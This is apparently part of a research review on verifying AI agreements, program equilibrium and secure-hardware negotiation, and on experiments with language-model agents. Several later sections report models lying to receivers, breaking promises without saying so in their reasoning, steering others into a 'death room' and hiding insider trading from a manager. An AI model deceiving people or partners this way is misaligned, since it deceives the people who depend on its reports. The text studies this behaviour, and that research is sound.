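*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford and many other institutions, is more optimistic. Even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, it finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. It estimates that with serious effort, they could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years. This is compatible with Baker's caution, because both expect that states would first have to build much of the system.

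### Hidden sites and better algorithms

Even excellent monitoring of declared data centers may not deter a state that can cheat elsewhere. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but would find only 30% of secret sites. A state that wanted to cheat would build a secret site, where its chance of being caught is 30%. In the earlier example, that chance is enough to deter cheating if the shared danger has lowered T to 3.2, even with false alarms, but it is far too low if T is 5.

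Larger secret sites are easier to find. Katzke and Futerman argue that satellites and similar methods would easily detect the construction of enormous data centers, and that monitoring from a distance would not expose further secrets. A state could try to avoid detection by using many small sites, but it would then have to coordinate training among them. How well that works depends partly on technology and may change during the life of an agreement.

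Algorithmic progress is harder to monitor. Suppose states cap the computing power used in each training run, and every year better algorithms halve the amount needed to reach a given level of capability. After three years, a run at the cap could match one that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. Inspectors could confirm perfect compliance while AI became much more dangerous. The states could lower the cap each year, but to choose the right level they would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and developers have good reasons to keep that secret.

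Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Limits on research would close an important loophole, but they would be much harder to verify than limits on training runs, because a few researchers can develop a new idea on ordinary computers. Monitoring might work better if AI systems come to do most of the research, because thousands of them would use a lot of computing power.

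### What have the United States and China agreed to?

The current talks grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) notes that Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. On September 20 the United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, but kept its export controls on chips out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

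After a summit in Washington later that week, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Public reports don't make clear whether the dialogue took place.

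Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no plan to verify this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety but gives no details. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

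*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work. The agreement would be extremely hard to verify, because a rival would have to inspect the systems that control a state's weapons, which are among the last things any state would show it. Even then, inspectors might learn that an officer must press a button but not whether the officer has time to question the AI's recommendation.

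In the detection formula, the probability of catching a violation is close to zero. The agreement will therefore hold only if each state prefers to keep humans in control when its rival does too. This seems likely for nuclear weapons, because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. It is less likely for drones or cyberattacks, where waiting for a human could mean losing.

A warning sent through the incident channel would be easier to check than silence. If China warned that an AI system had escaped into American networks, American experts could look for it. But if China sent no warning, the United States couldn't tell whether nothing had happened, China hadn't noticed an incident, or China was hiding one. A state might also stay silent because a warning would reveal how capable its AI was, as in Ding's model of rival developers.

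Testing before deployment is probably the most promising subject for a verifiable agreement. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries share their approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. If they agreed on a test, developers could eventually use cryptography to prove their results. Such an agreement would still not cover models that a state never released, including secret military ones.

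MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries' AI dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices and not turn into arms-control negotiations. They recommend that each delegation include real technical experts, partly because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Such an exchange is probably easier to sustain while the two countries are fighting over chips. But verification tools take years to develop, and governments that wait until they want a binding agreement may not have suitable tools. Shih and colleagues therefore also consider how the two countries could advance research that both trust. For example, engineers from both sides could try to defeat the same monitoring device before either government had to rely on it.

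## Could AI agents make binding deals by proving facts about themselves?

Anyone with access to a computer program can read it before it runs, which inspectors can't do with a government's intentions. If AI agents, which act on behalf of people, companies or states, could read each other's code, each could make its own behavior depend on what it found. Game theorists have shown that such agents could keep agreements that would otherwise fail. Their theorems describe ideal programs, which are very different from current AI systems.

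### Programs that read each other

In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Oesterheld describes two players who each choose between taking $1 and giving the other player $3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both take the $1, although each would get $3 if both gave.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, lets each player submit a program that makes the choice. Each program can read the other's text first. Both players could submit this program:

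If the other program is identical to this one, give.
Otherwise, take.

The two copies match, so both give and each player gets $3. A player who submitted anything else would face a program that takes, and would get at most $1. Neither player gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The players meet only once, and they need no court because neither can change its program after submitting it.

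But the programs must match exactly, so if one programmer types an extra space, both programs take. Oesterheld told Filan that people would find it very hard to write matching programs without talking first.

A program could instead run the other program and copy its choice. But if both do this, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that gives unconditionally with a small probability, such as 5%. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one gives without simulating. Each earlier simulation then copies that choice in turn, so both programs always give. With a probability of 5%, this takes about 20 runs on average.

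A program that always takes would exploit the unconditional giving 5% of the time and earn $1.15 on average, still far less than $3. Extra spaces no longer matter, because the program responds to what the other program does, not to how its code is written.

Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use mathematical proof instead of simulation. One of their programs cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two such programs can find the proof, even though this looks just as circular as simulation. Oesterheld likes this approach but questions how many real programs anyone could prove such things about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulation more practical. They also point out that Oesterheld's original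 program doesn't work in general with three or more players, and they develop programs that can reach a wider range of agreements.

### What conditional commitments can achieve

People can also use contracts, lawyers and advertisements to commit to actions that depend on what others do. Such commitments can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

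They avoid this problem by letting each commitment device respond to the other device rather than to the other device's action. For example, two divorcing spouses might each hire a lawyer known to be either flexible or tough. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching to a tough one.

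For any game with two players and finitely many actions, Kalai and colleagues prove that the right set of devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its punishment payoff. A player's punishment payoff is the most it can get when the other player tries to keep that payoff as low as possible. Economists call results like this folk theorems.

In the game with $3 gifts, the punishment payoff is $1. One program could therefore always give while the other gave only 60% of the time. The first player would get $1.80 on average and the second $3.40. The first player would accept this because switching to any other program would leave it with at most $1.

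Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem for programs, but only for outcomes that players can reach by randomizing separately. Some outcomes require them to randomize together. Suppose two players get 2 each if both fight over a prize and nothing if both give it up. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If the players randomize separately and have equal average payoffs, they can get at most 3.125 each, because they sometimes both fight or both give up. If they flip a shared coin to decide who fights, they average 5 each. In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, the players create such a coin by each submitting a random number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. Neither player can bias the result if the other chooses at random.

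### When players have private information

These theorems assume that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends them to players with private information. But the players there can't prove what they know, so their devices have to rely on the players' reports. An agreement also has to give every type of player a reason to report truthfully, which economists call incentive compatibility.

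This condition can rule out peace in the earlier crisis between two states. State 2 expects 0.6 from a war if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that State 2 has a 25% chance of being strong. A peaceful deal has to give a strong State 2 at least 0.6. A weak State 2 could claim to be strong, so the deal has to give it just as much. That leaves State 1 with at most 0.4, but it expects 0.5 from war. So no agreement can guarantee peace, even if both states can bind themselves perfectly.

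Proof of strength would remove this obstacle, since a weak state couldn't pass as strong. But inspections would also reveal State 2's weak point, and a state that offered them unconditionally would expose itself before knowing how its rival would use the information.

### Revealing information only to a partner bound by the deal

DiGiovanni and Clifton let commitment devices control disclosure as well as actions. In their theorem, the players choose an outcome and a device that follows two rules:

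- Reveal private information to each player that uses the agreed device, and to nobody else.
- If everyone uses the agreed device, carry out the agreed actions. If one player doesn't, punish that player.

They prove that every feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each type of player at least its punishment payoff. Players no longer need a separate reason to report truthfully, because they can't disclose anything false.

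In the proof, if all players use the agreed device, they learn each other's types and can carry out the deal. If one player uses a different device, the others still share their information with each other, so they can coordinate the punishment. That player learns nothing from them and gets at most its punishment payoff. The deal gives it at least that much, so it has no reason to use a different device.

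Disclosure has to be conditional for the punishment to work. The punishment payoff assumes that a player who breaks the deal doesn't know the others' private information. If the others had already revealed everything, that player could use that information to escape the punishment or exploit them. This is why earlier work by Peters and Szentes, which used devices that disclose unconditionally, could support only a smaller set of outcomes.

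The devices also avoid circular reasoning, because each checks which device the other player has chosen, and it can do this before either discloses anything. If each device disclosed only after seeing the other disclose, both might wait forever.

#### How the deal would prevent the war

Suppose both states use devices that give State 2 a payoff of 0.7 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. State 1's device also commits State 1 to leave the weak point alone. State 2's device commits State 2 to admit inspectors if State 1 uses the agreed device, and otherwise to reject every offer and fight.

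The table compares this deal with the original crisis, in which State 1 makes one offer without inspections, and with two other outcomes that the theorem allows.

| Outcome | State 1's average payoff | State 2's payoff if strong | State 2's payoff if weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offer, no inspections | 0.65 | 0.6 (war) | 0.2 |
| Agreed devices, with the deal above | 0.675 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Agreed devices, with terms that favor State 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
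| Agreed devices that always lead to war | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Under the deal above, State 1 and a strong State 2 both do better than in the original crisis, and a weak State 2 does no worse. If State 1 used a different device, it would face a war worth 0.5 on average and would not learn where the weak point was.

But the last two rows are also equilibria, and in both, State 1 does worse than it did before the devices existed. It can't escape by refusing to commit, because State 2's device then fights even if accepting State 1's offer would be better for State 2. The devices can also make war certain. Each state then expects the other to fight no matter what, so neither gains by choosing a different device.

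The theorem therefore shows that good agreements are possible, but not which outcome the players will choose. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that agents with different ideas of fairness may fail to agree on one. Cheap talk could help. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a buyer and seller who can each sign any of the contracts in an estate agent's office. They are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but probably will if they can talk first. Talking helps less when each side prefers a different contract and insists on it.

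The theorem also assumes that each player can prove all its private information. Conditional disclosure makes agents more willing to share the evidence they have, but it doesn't give them new ways to prove things. For example, if an agent could prove its military strength but not its willingness to fight, the deal would still have to give it a reason to be honest about its willingness.

### Making the devices work as programs

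The theorem's devices are as fragile as Tennenholtz's program, because each cooperates only with the exact devices in the agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also extend Oesterheld's program to cases with private information. Their program simulates the other programs to check whether they would disclose their information and carry out the deal. If they all would, it also discloses its information and carries out the deal.

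As in Oesterheld's version, the program sometimes cooperates without running another simulation, so that the simulations end. Private information makes this harder, because an agent may need to know the others' types before it can carry out its part of the deal. The program therefore decides on disclosure and action separately, and it sometimes cuts simulations short.

Adding players can also keep the simulations from ending. With three players, each run can simulate two other programs, and each of those simulations can start two more. If each run stopped independently, new runs could appear faster than old ones ended. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a shared random signal that stops all runs at the same depth together. The signal doesn't reveal a program's depth, so a program can't use it to cooperate in a simulation and then break the deal in the real game.

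The unconditional cooperation leaves the program slightly open to exploitation. If its probability at each step is ε, an agent can gain at most

u[1/(1 − ε)² − 1]

by breaking the deal, where u is the largest payoff that any player can get in the game. That is about 2% of u when ε is 1%, and about 11% when ε is 5%. A smaller ε reduces this loss but requires longer chains of simulation.

That could be a serious problem for large AI models, which are expensive to run even once. Nobody has shown how to build the full program from neural networks. DiGiovanni and Clifton think it should be possible to replace its fixed decision rules with learned strategies, but they leave the question open.

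### How does an agent know it has seen the true code?

The main objection to all these schemes is that an agent could show its partner one program and run another. It might also show its real code while its owner remains able to replace that code. The partner needs evidence that the code is genuine and that it will control what the agent does. Sharing the code could also expose private information that the agent wanted to disclose only under certain conditions.

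DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge these problems and suggest two approaches. Agents could keep the code for their strategy separate from their private information, and share only the strategy. Or they could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's full code but not act outside the box. The copies would report only the commitment devices' outputs. If a copy tried to send out information that another agent's device had withheld, the box would delete its contents.

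This addresses the privacy problem well but doesn't fully solve the identity problem. The box can't show that the copy inside matches the agent outside, or that the agent will follow the result. Cryptographic proofs of which model gave an answer, and remote attestation of the code on a chip, could supply some of the missing evidence. But another agent can't simply read a language model's commitments from its weights. Even if an agent correctly identifies its partner's model, that model might act differently in a situation that nobody tested.

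DiGiovanni and Clifton present their framework as an ideal that shows what very transparent agents could achieve without a trusted third party. They don't claim that current AI systems can do all this. They also warn that agents from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), agents make binding deals without sharing code. Each agent proposes an action, sees the whole plan, and then decides whether to commit to it. The plan becomes binding only if everyone commits. In simulated social dilemmas, agents trained this way achieved higher returns than agents trained with several other methods. But the simulated environment enforces the plan, so real agents would need another way to enforce it.

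Enforcement is easiest when the promised action takes place inside a computer. A program can hold a payment and a file and release both at once, but it can't stop a state from launching a missile. The closest practical substitutes for the theorem's devices therefore involve trading information.

### Negotiating inside tamper-resistant hardware

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to show it to the buyer, who can then use it without paying. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution that combines AI agents with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that outsiders can't easily read or alter. The name combines NDA (non-disclosure agreement) with AI.

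The inventor and the buyer each send an agent into the protected environment. The inventor's agent reveals the whole idea, and the agents bargain over a price. If both accept, the hardware releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor; otherwise, it deletes everything.

Suppose an invention is worth $8 million with the buyer's investment and $4 million if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the inventor keeps it secret and gets $4 million. With protection, the agents in the model split the extra $4 million equally, so the buyer pays $6 million and gains $2 million. As in the dispute between states, one side shares its information only if the other is bound to use it as agreed.

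Cryptography could instead let the inventor prove selected facts about the idea, but buyers may not know which facts to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, when the product is actually an elephant. An agent that sees the whole product avoids this mistake. It also prevents the leak that occurs when rivals learn from a proof that something is possible, as a competing AI developer can from a safety warning.

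#### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

The companies that run the hardware might steal a sufficiently valuable secret. Stephenson and colleagues therefore divide the secret among several providers, so that k of them would have to work together to read it. If p is the chance of detecting each provider's breach and C is the penalty for each provider if they are caught, the arrangement protects secrets worth up to

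Φ = kC[1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k.

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that the whole group escapes detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each provider's penalty is $10 million and the chance of detecting each breach is 50%. A single provider can then protect a secret worth up to $10 million, and three providers can protect one worth up to $210 million. If the chance of detection is only 20%, three providers can protect a secret worth up to about $29 million.

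If an invention is worth more than the limit, the inventor can reveal a part worth Φ and keep the rest secret. This works for a divisible invention but may not for a single fact, such as the location of a state's weak point. The formula also holds only if someone can collect the penalty. A court might fine a company that runs data centers, but it could hardly fine a foreign intelligence agency.

#### What if the agents make mistakes?

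The buyer's agent might pay too much or offer too little. Stephenson and colleagues limit the damage by capping its budget and letting the inventor's agent reject low offers. In one example, the most valuable invention is worth 1 and the buyer's agent aims to pay 60% of each invention's value. The buyer's expected gain falls to zero when the size of the payment errors reaches 0.4 without a budget cap, or 0.6 with one.

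These errors are random and average out to zero. A persuasive seller's agent might instead push the buyer's agent to overpay every time. The budget would still cap the loss on each deal, but the buyer might lose money on most deals. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that the results could change if errors grow with an invention's complexity, and that attackers can sometimes extract secrets from real hardware.

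### Can an agent promise to forget?

Deleting a failed negotiation commits the agents to forgetting it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies this kind of commitment more generally. People can't choose to forget what they have learned, but the owner of an AI agent can end a session and delete its records. If secure hardware proves the deletion, other players can rely on it.

Forgetting can even benefit the one who forgets. In one of their examples, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days. The customer values the product equally on both days, and that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shopkeeper who remembers charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. The customer expects this and sometimes refuses the first offer to avoid a higher price later, so the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average. A shopkeeper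 who can't remember the first day charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average, because the customer can no longer get a lower price on the second day by refusing the first offer.

Schlegel and Sun also imagine two countries whose generals inspect each other's bases, negotiate a settlement, and then forget the tactics and weapons they saw. The theorem on conditional disclosure covers only a single game, but a real state that learned its rival's weak point could attack it years later. An AI inspector that reported only the agreed settlement and then deleted its records would reduce this danger. The settlement would still reveal some information. In the deal above, a payoff of 0.7 shows that State 2 is strong, but not where the weak point is.

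The inspector would also need accurate information about the base. Secure hardware can prove that a program processed certain data and deleted them, but it can't prove that the cameras weren't filming decoys. The host would want to be sure that no copy of the data had left the hardware before the deletion. Schlegel and Sun note that attackers have found ways to infer secrets from a chip's timing and memory use.

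### Do language models respond to proof that they are secure?

Even perfectly secure hardware is of little use if the agents running on it don't act as though it is secure. A language model can't observe the computer it runs on, so it has to rely on what appears in its input. A test of private negotiations in the board game Diplomacy led Bottazzi and Park to study this problem in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026). They expected AI players to form more and stronger alliances when they had a secure place to negotiate, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

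They then asked ten language models to represent inventors answering a buyer's questions. Each model handled ten inventions under four conditions, five times each, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each answer from 0 (revealed nothing about the invention) to 1 (revealed everything).

| What the inventor's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a secure environment | 0.303 |
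| It was in a secure environment, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| The same claim, and a security check that passed | 0.468 |
| The same claim, and a security check that failed | 0.091 |

The bare claim raised average disclosure by 0.142, about six times as much as the passed check added. The failed check had a much larger effect. All ten models disclosed 40% to 99% less than they had after the bare claim.

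The average effect of a passed check is small, but the effect varies widely between models. Seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.569 to 0.163. A developer therefore can't assume that a proof of security will have the same effect on another company's agent as on its own.

Some of this caution may be sensible. The models receive the check's result only as text, which a buyer could fake. A buyer trying to steal an invention would have a reason to fake a passed check but not a failed one, so a failure is more believable. But a thief could make the bare claim too, so the models seem to have made a mistake by giving away more information, on average, in response to cheap talk.

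The experiment measured trust only indirectly. None of the models was in a secure environment, the check was simulated, and a model might withhold details for reasons unrelated to security. The ten models date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently. Even so, the results suggest that developers shouldn't leave the security decision to the language model. Ordinary software could verify the hardware's proof and give the agent the secret only if the check passed. The agent would still have to decide how much to reveal, but it could no longer leak the invention just because a buyer told it the environment was safe.

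## How do current AI agents behave when only some claims can be checked?

Language models revealed more of an invention when a prompt merely claimed that they were running in secure hardware, which suggests that they believe some claims too easily. In other experiments, they doubted true claims. Researchers have now tested AI agents as both senders and receivers, with different amounts of checking, to see what the senders claim and what the receivers believe.

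### What do senders do when checks are limited?

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five language models play MixTalk, a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender acts for a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim, or someone selling a used car. It knows 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4, and the receiver has tools for checking half of them. For example, a recruiter can check a coding test score but not teamwork.

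Each claim reduces the sender's reward, and each check reduces the receiver's. The receiver can make only a limited number of checks, with the limit ranging from two to eight, and then estimates all the facts. The sender is rewarded for accurate estimates of some facts and high estimates of others, but it gets no reward for the episode if a fully reliable check contradicts one of its claims. Each of the 25 sender-receiver pairings played 90 episodes at each game size.

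To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers replayed one pairing, Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, under two other sets of rules. When the receiver could not check any claims, the sender lied much more about both kinds of fact. When the receiver saw the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped lying and left out unfavorable facts instead.

Under the original rules, Grok exaggerated uncheckable facts about twice as much as it misstated checkable ones in games with 12 facts, and more than four times as much in games with 24, by the paper's weighted measures. This is roughly what the theory predicts for senders.

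Receivers fit the theory less well. They should be most suspicious of missing facts when claims are easy to prove, but GPT-5-mini became more pessimistic about them as checking got weaker. In the larger games, senders left out between 50% and 77% of the information, weighted by its importance to them. Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini still assumed, on average, that the missing facts were about as good as they would have guessed before hearing anything. Some pessimism would have been sensible, because a sender trying to get a high estimate has more reason to pay to report good facts than bad ones, even though it might leave out a good fact to save money. In the smaller games, all five receivers were slightly pessimistic.

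### Why were good senders often poor receivers?

Mahmud and colleagues found that models that did well as senders tended to do badly as receivers, which they describe as a tradeoff between offense and defense. Their results for the games with 12 facts suggest a more ordinary explanation.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Spending on checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
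| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The receivers were almost equally accurate, and each one's payoff was close to its accuracy minus its spending on checks. Kimi K2, the best sender, was a poor receiver mainly because it bought too many checks, and there is little sign that it was easier to fool. GPT-4.1-mini was weak in both roles, so it doesn't fit the tradeoff between sending and receiving. With only five models, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

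The researchers also tried to improve Grok as a receiver without retraining it. They recorded which checks the best receiver bought in each episode, then added a summary and a suggested spending limit to Grok's prompt. Grok's average payoff rose by 0.8% in the smaller games and 6.5% in the larger ones. Nearly all of the gain came from spending up to 19% less on checks, with no loss of accuracy. The test reused the senders' original messages, so no sender could take advantage of a receiver that checked less.

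### Do random audits make explanations credible?

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studies a trader who needs a risk manager's approval, with GPT-4.1 playing both roles. The trader can support a proposal with a short explanation and four structured claims, such as whether the trade is a hedge and whether its risk is within the limit. The risk manager audits some proposals at random. For each setting, Bańka and Chudziak ran 200 episodes with each of five random seeds. About half of the episodes involved trades that obeyed the rules but came close to a limit.

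With structured claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of these borderline trades. Without structured claims, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. Fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the rules.

Approvals were just as high with no audits at all, so this doesn't show that audits made the claims credible. The risk manager also followed a fixed rule that rejected most borderline proposals submitted without claims, so the penalty for making no claim was part of the experiment's design. Every borderline trade was acceptable, so a manager that believed every claim would have done well on them.

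The paper's payoffs also give reason to doubt that audits deterred lying. In one test, the trader gained 2 from getting a bad trade approved and lost 1 if caught, and the risk manager audited 30% of proposals. Even if every audit caught every lie, lying would gain the trader 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 on average. A rational trader would have lied, yet only 0.4% of approved trades were bad. GPT-4.1 may have reported its figures accurately even when lying would have benefited it.

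The experiment also assumed perfect audits. It had no version in which the trader gave an explanation without structured claims, so it can't separate the value of checkable claims from the value of extra information.

Audits can make explanations worse. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested five models that had to report which factors had influenced a decision. Under a rule called proportional auditing, the models more often reported that an influential factor had no influence, presumably because such reports were checked less often.

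### What does talk achieve when nobody can check it?

Even unchecked messages can change how agents behave. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested small open models from four families, Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5, each with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Each of 19,200 pairs of agents played one of four games for ten rounds, with or without exchanging a one-sentence message before each round. The games ranged from a prisoner's dilemma to one in which the players had aligned interests.

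Messages made agents change their actions less often, in 19% of rounds instead of 64%. Agents also cooperated more, and their average payoffs rose by between 0.4 and 1.0 points a round on a scale from 0 to 5. Switching fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen but only 8 for Falcon, and messages increased it in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting.

Much of this improvement came from correcting odd behavior. In the game where the players' interests agreed, one action was better whatever the partner did, so there was no good reason to switch. Without messages, Qwen still switched actions almost every round.

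The researchers then kept the history of play fixed and changed only the latest message. A real message from the partner reduced Qwen's expected switching by 13 points compared with no message, while irrelevant text reduced it by 7. For Falcon, irrelevant text reduced switching as much as a real message did. The same irrelevant text increased switching in all four models when the prompt presented it as the partner's message. So the message's content mattered for Qwen, but some of the benefit came from having more text in the prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing an internal signal that distinguished cooperative from selfish messages raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%, although the researchers didn't test whether removing a random signal would do the same.

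An AI agent can behave more steadily without keeping its promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, assigned public promises to nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-round games. The models broke their promises in 57% of scenarios, and most did so without mentioning it in their reasoning.

In a second experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents chose their own announcements over ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the group's reward depended on whoever made the least effort, but broke 62% of its announcements in a game where someone had to make a sacrifice for everyone's benefit. This contrast fits the expectation that cheap talk is more honest when interests overlap. But broken promises sometimes helped the group. When Llama 4 agents split a restaurant bill, they nearly always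 announced an expensive meal and then ordered a cheap one, which left all of them better off.

When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others ignored them, which produced payoff differences that lasted all ten rounds.

### Do agents believe honest warnings?

In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents in a Minecraft world choose between four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone, 1 each to two agents and nothing to a larger group. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses 1 point. One agent knows which room this is, and the others don't know that anyone knows. The agents have 35 seconds to talk and another 35 to choose, with some leeway for slow models.

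The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, in 392 runs. Each model was the informed agent 49 times. Informed agents behaved deceptively in 73% of runs, counting silence as deception. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for three models. Grok most often stayed silent, while Claude Opus 5 usually proposed the death room to another agent. Deception brought little benefit, because honest informed agents also usually got a food room to themselves.

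Honest warnings often failed. In the 79 honest runs, about half of the 237 receivers voiced doubt. Of those who did, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. Even when the informed agent named the death room outright, at least one agent entered it in 81% of runs.

Some doubt was reasonable, since an agent could call a safe room deadly to keep it for itself. Suppose a receiver would have the room to itself if it ignored the warning, and would otherwise share another room with one agent. If p is the probability that the warning is true, entering is worth 2 − 3p and going elsewhere is worth (1 + 2p)/3. The room had a 25% chance of being deadly before anyone spoke, and the receiver should heed the warning only if it raises that chance above about 45%. Informed agents hardly ever lied in this way, so a receiver that knew their record would have listened, but these receivers had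 no record to consult.

The doubt may not have caused the deaths, because models differed both in how often they voiced doubt and in how they chose rooms. However, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 each entered the death room much more often when they had voiced doubt. Other agents' plans don't explain the pattern, because only 15 of the 237 receivers were already assigned to the death room when the first warning came.

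Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models after a small change to the prompt, which now told all the agents that one of them knew the location. An agent entered the death room in one of the 229 honest runs, compared with 88% of honest runs before the change. This fits the theory of missing evidence, in which a sender can safely stay silent when receivers aren't sure it knows anything. Receivers also seem to have pressed the informed agent to identify itself. But some agents switched from silence to lying, and in 39 runs, 10% of the total, the informed agent falsely denied having the information.

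*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen in a scenario where the model had traded on inside information. Gemma's preference for hiding this was 33 percentage points higher when its manager did not already know the truth, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

Making a sender more honest did not always make receivers believe it. Casey and colleagues used two methods to reduce deception in Qwen3.6-27B, which had deceived in 86% of runs. Adjusting the model's internal activity eliminated deception, and additional training cut it to 6%. Receivers couldn't check the warnings from either version, but 37% openly doubted the trained model's short warnings, while only 4% doubted the adjusted model's longer ones.

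### How do agents compare with rational players and people?

Senders in these experiments often responded to checking in the direction theory predicts. Receivers treated missing facts too generously in MixTalk but were too skeptical in Four Bridges, where they rejected true warnings.

Models may make some of these mistakes because they fail to use what they have already worked out. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) decoded estimates of hidden facts, such as an opponent's cards, from the internal activity of three open models. The decoded estimates were mostly more accurate than the ones the models stated when asked, and acting optimally on the decoded estimates would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. Asking an agent what it believes may therefore be a poor way to predict what it will do.

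People in laboratory experiments also withhold bad news, and they trust silence too much, as the receivers in MixTalk did. Lorè and colleagues note that people often tell the truth more than theory predicts, and that receivers sometimes believe biased messages too readily and sometimes discount them too heavily. But these comparisons are loose because none of the four main experiments included human players.

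*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, and each reported at least one measurable difference. In one of them, GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly than people did. In a persuasion task in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), people asked their targets what they knew and wanted, but OpenAI's o1-preview did not. Much newer models might well do better.

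### Would agents acting for firms or governments behave this way?

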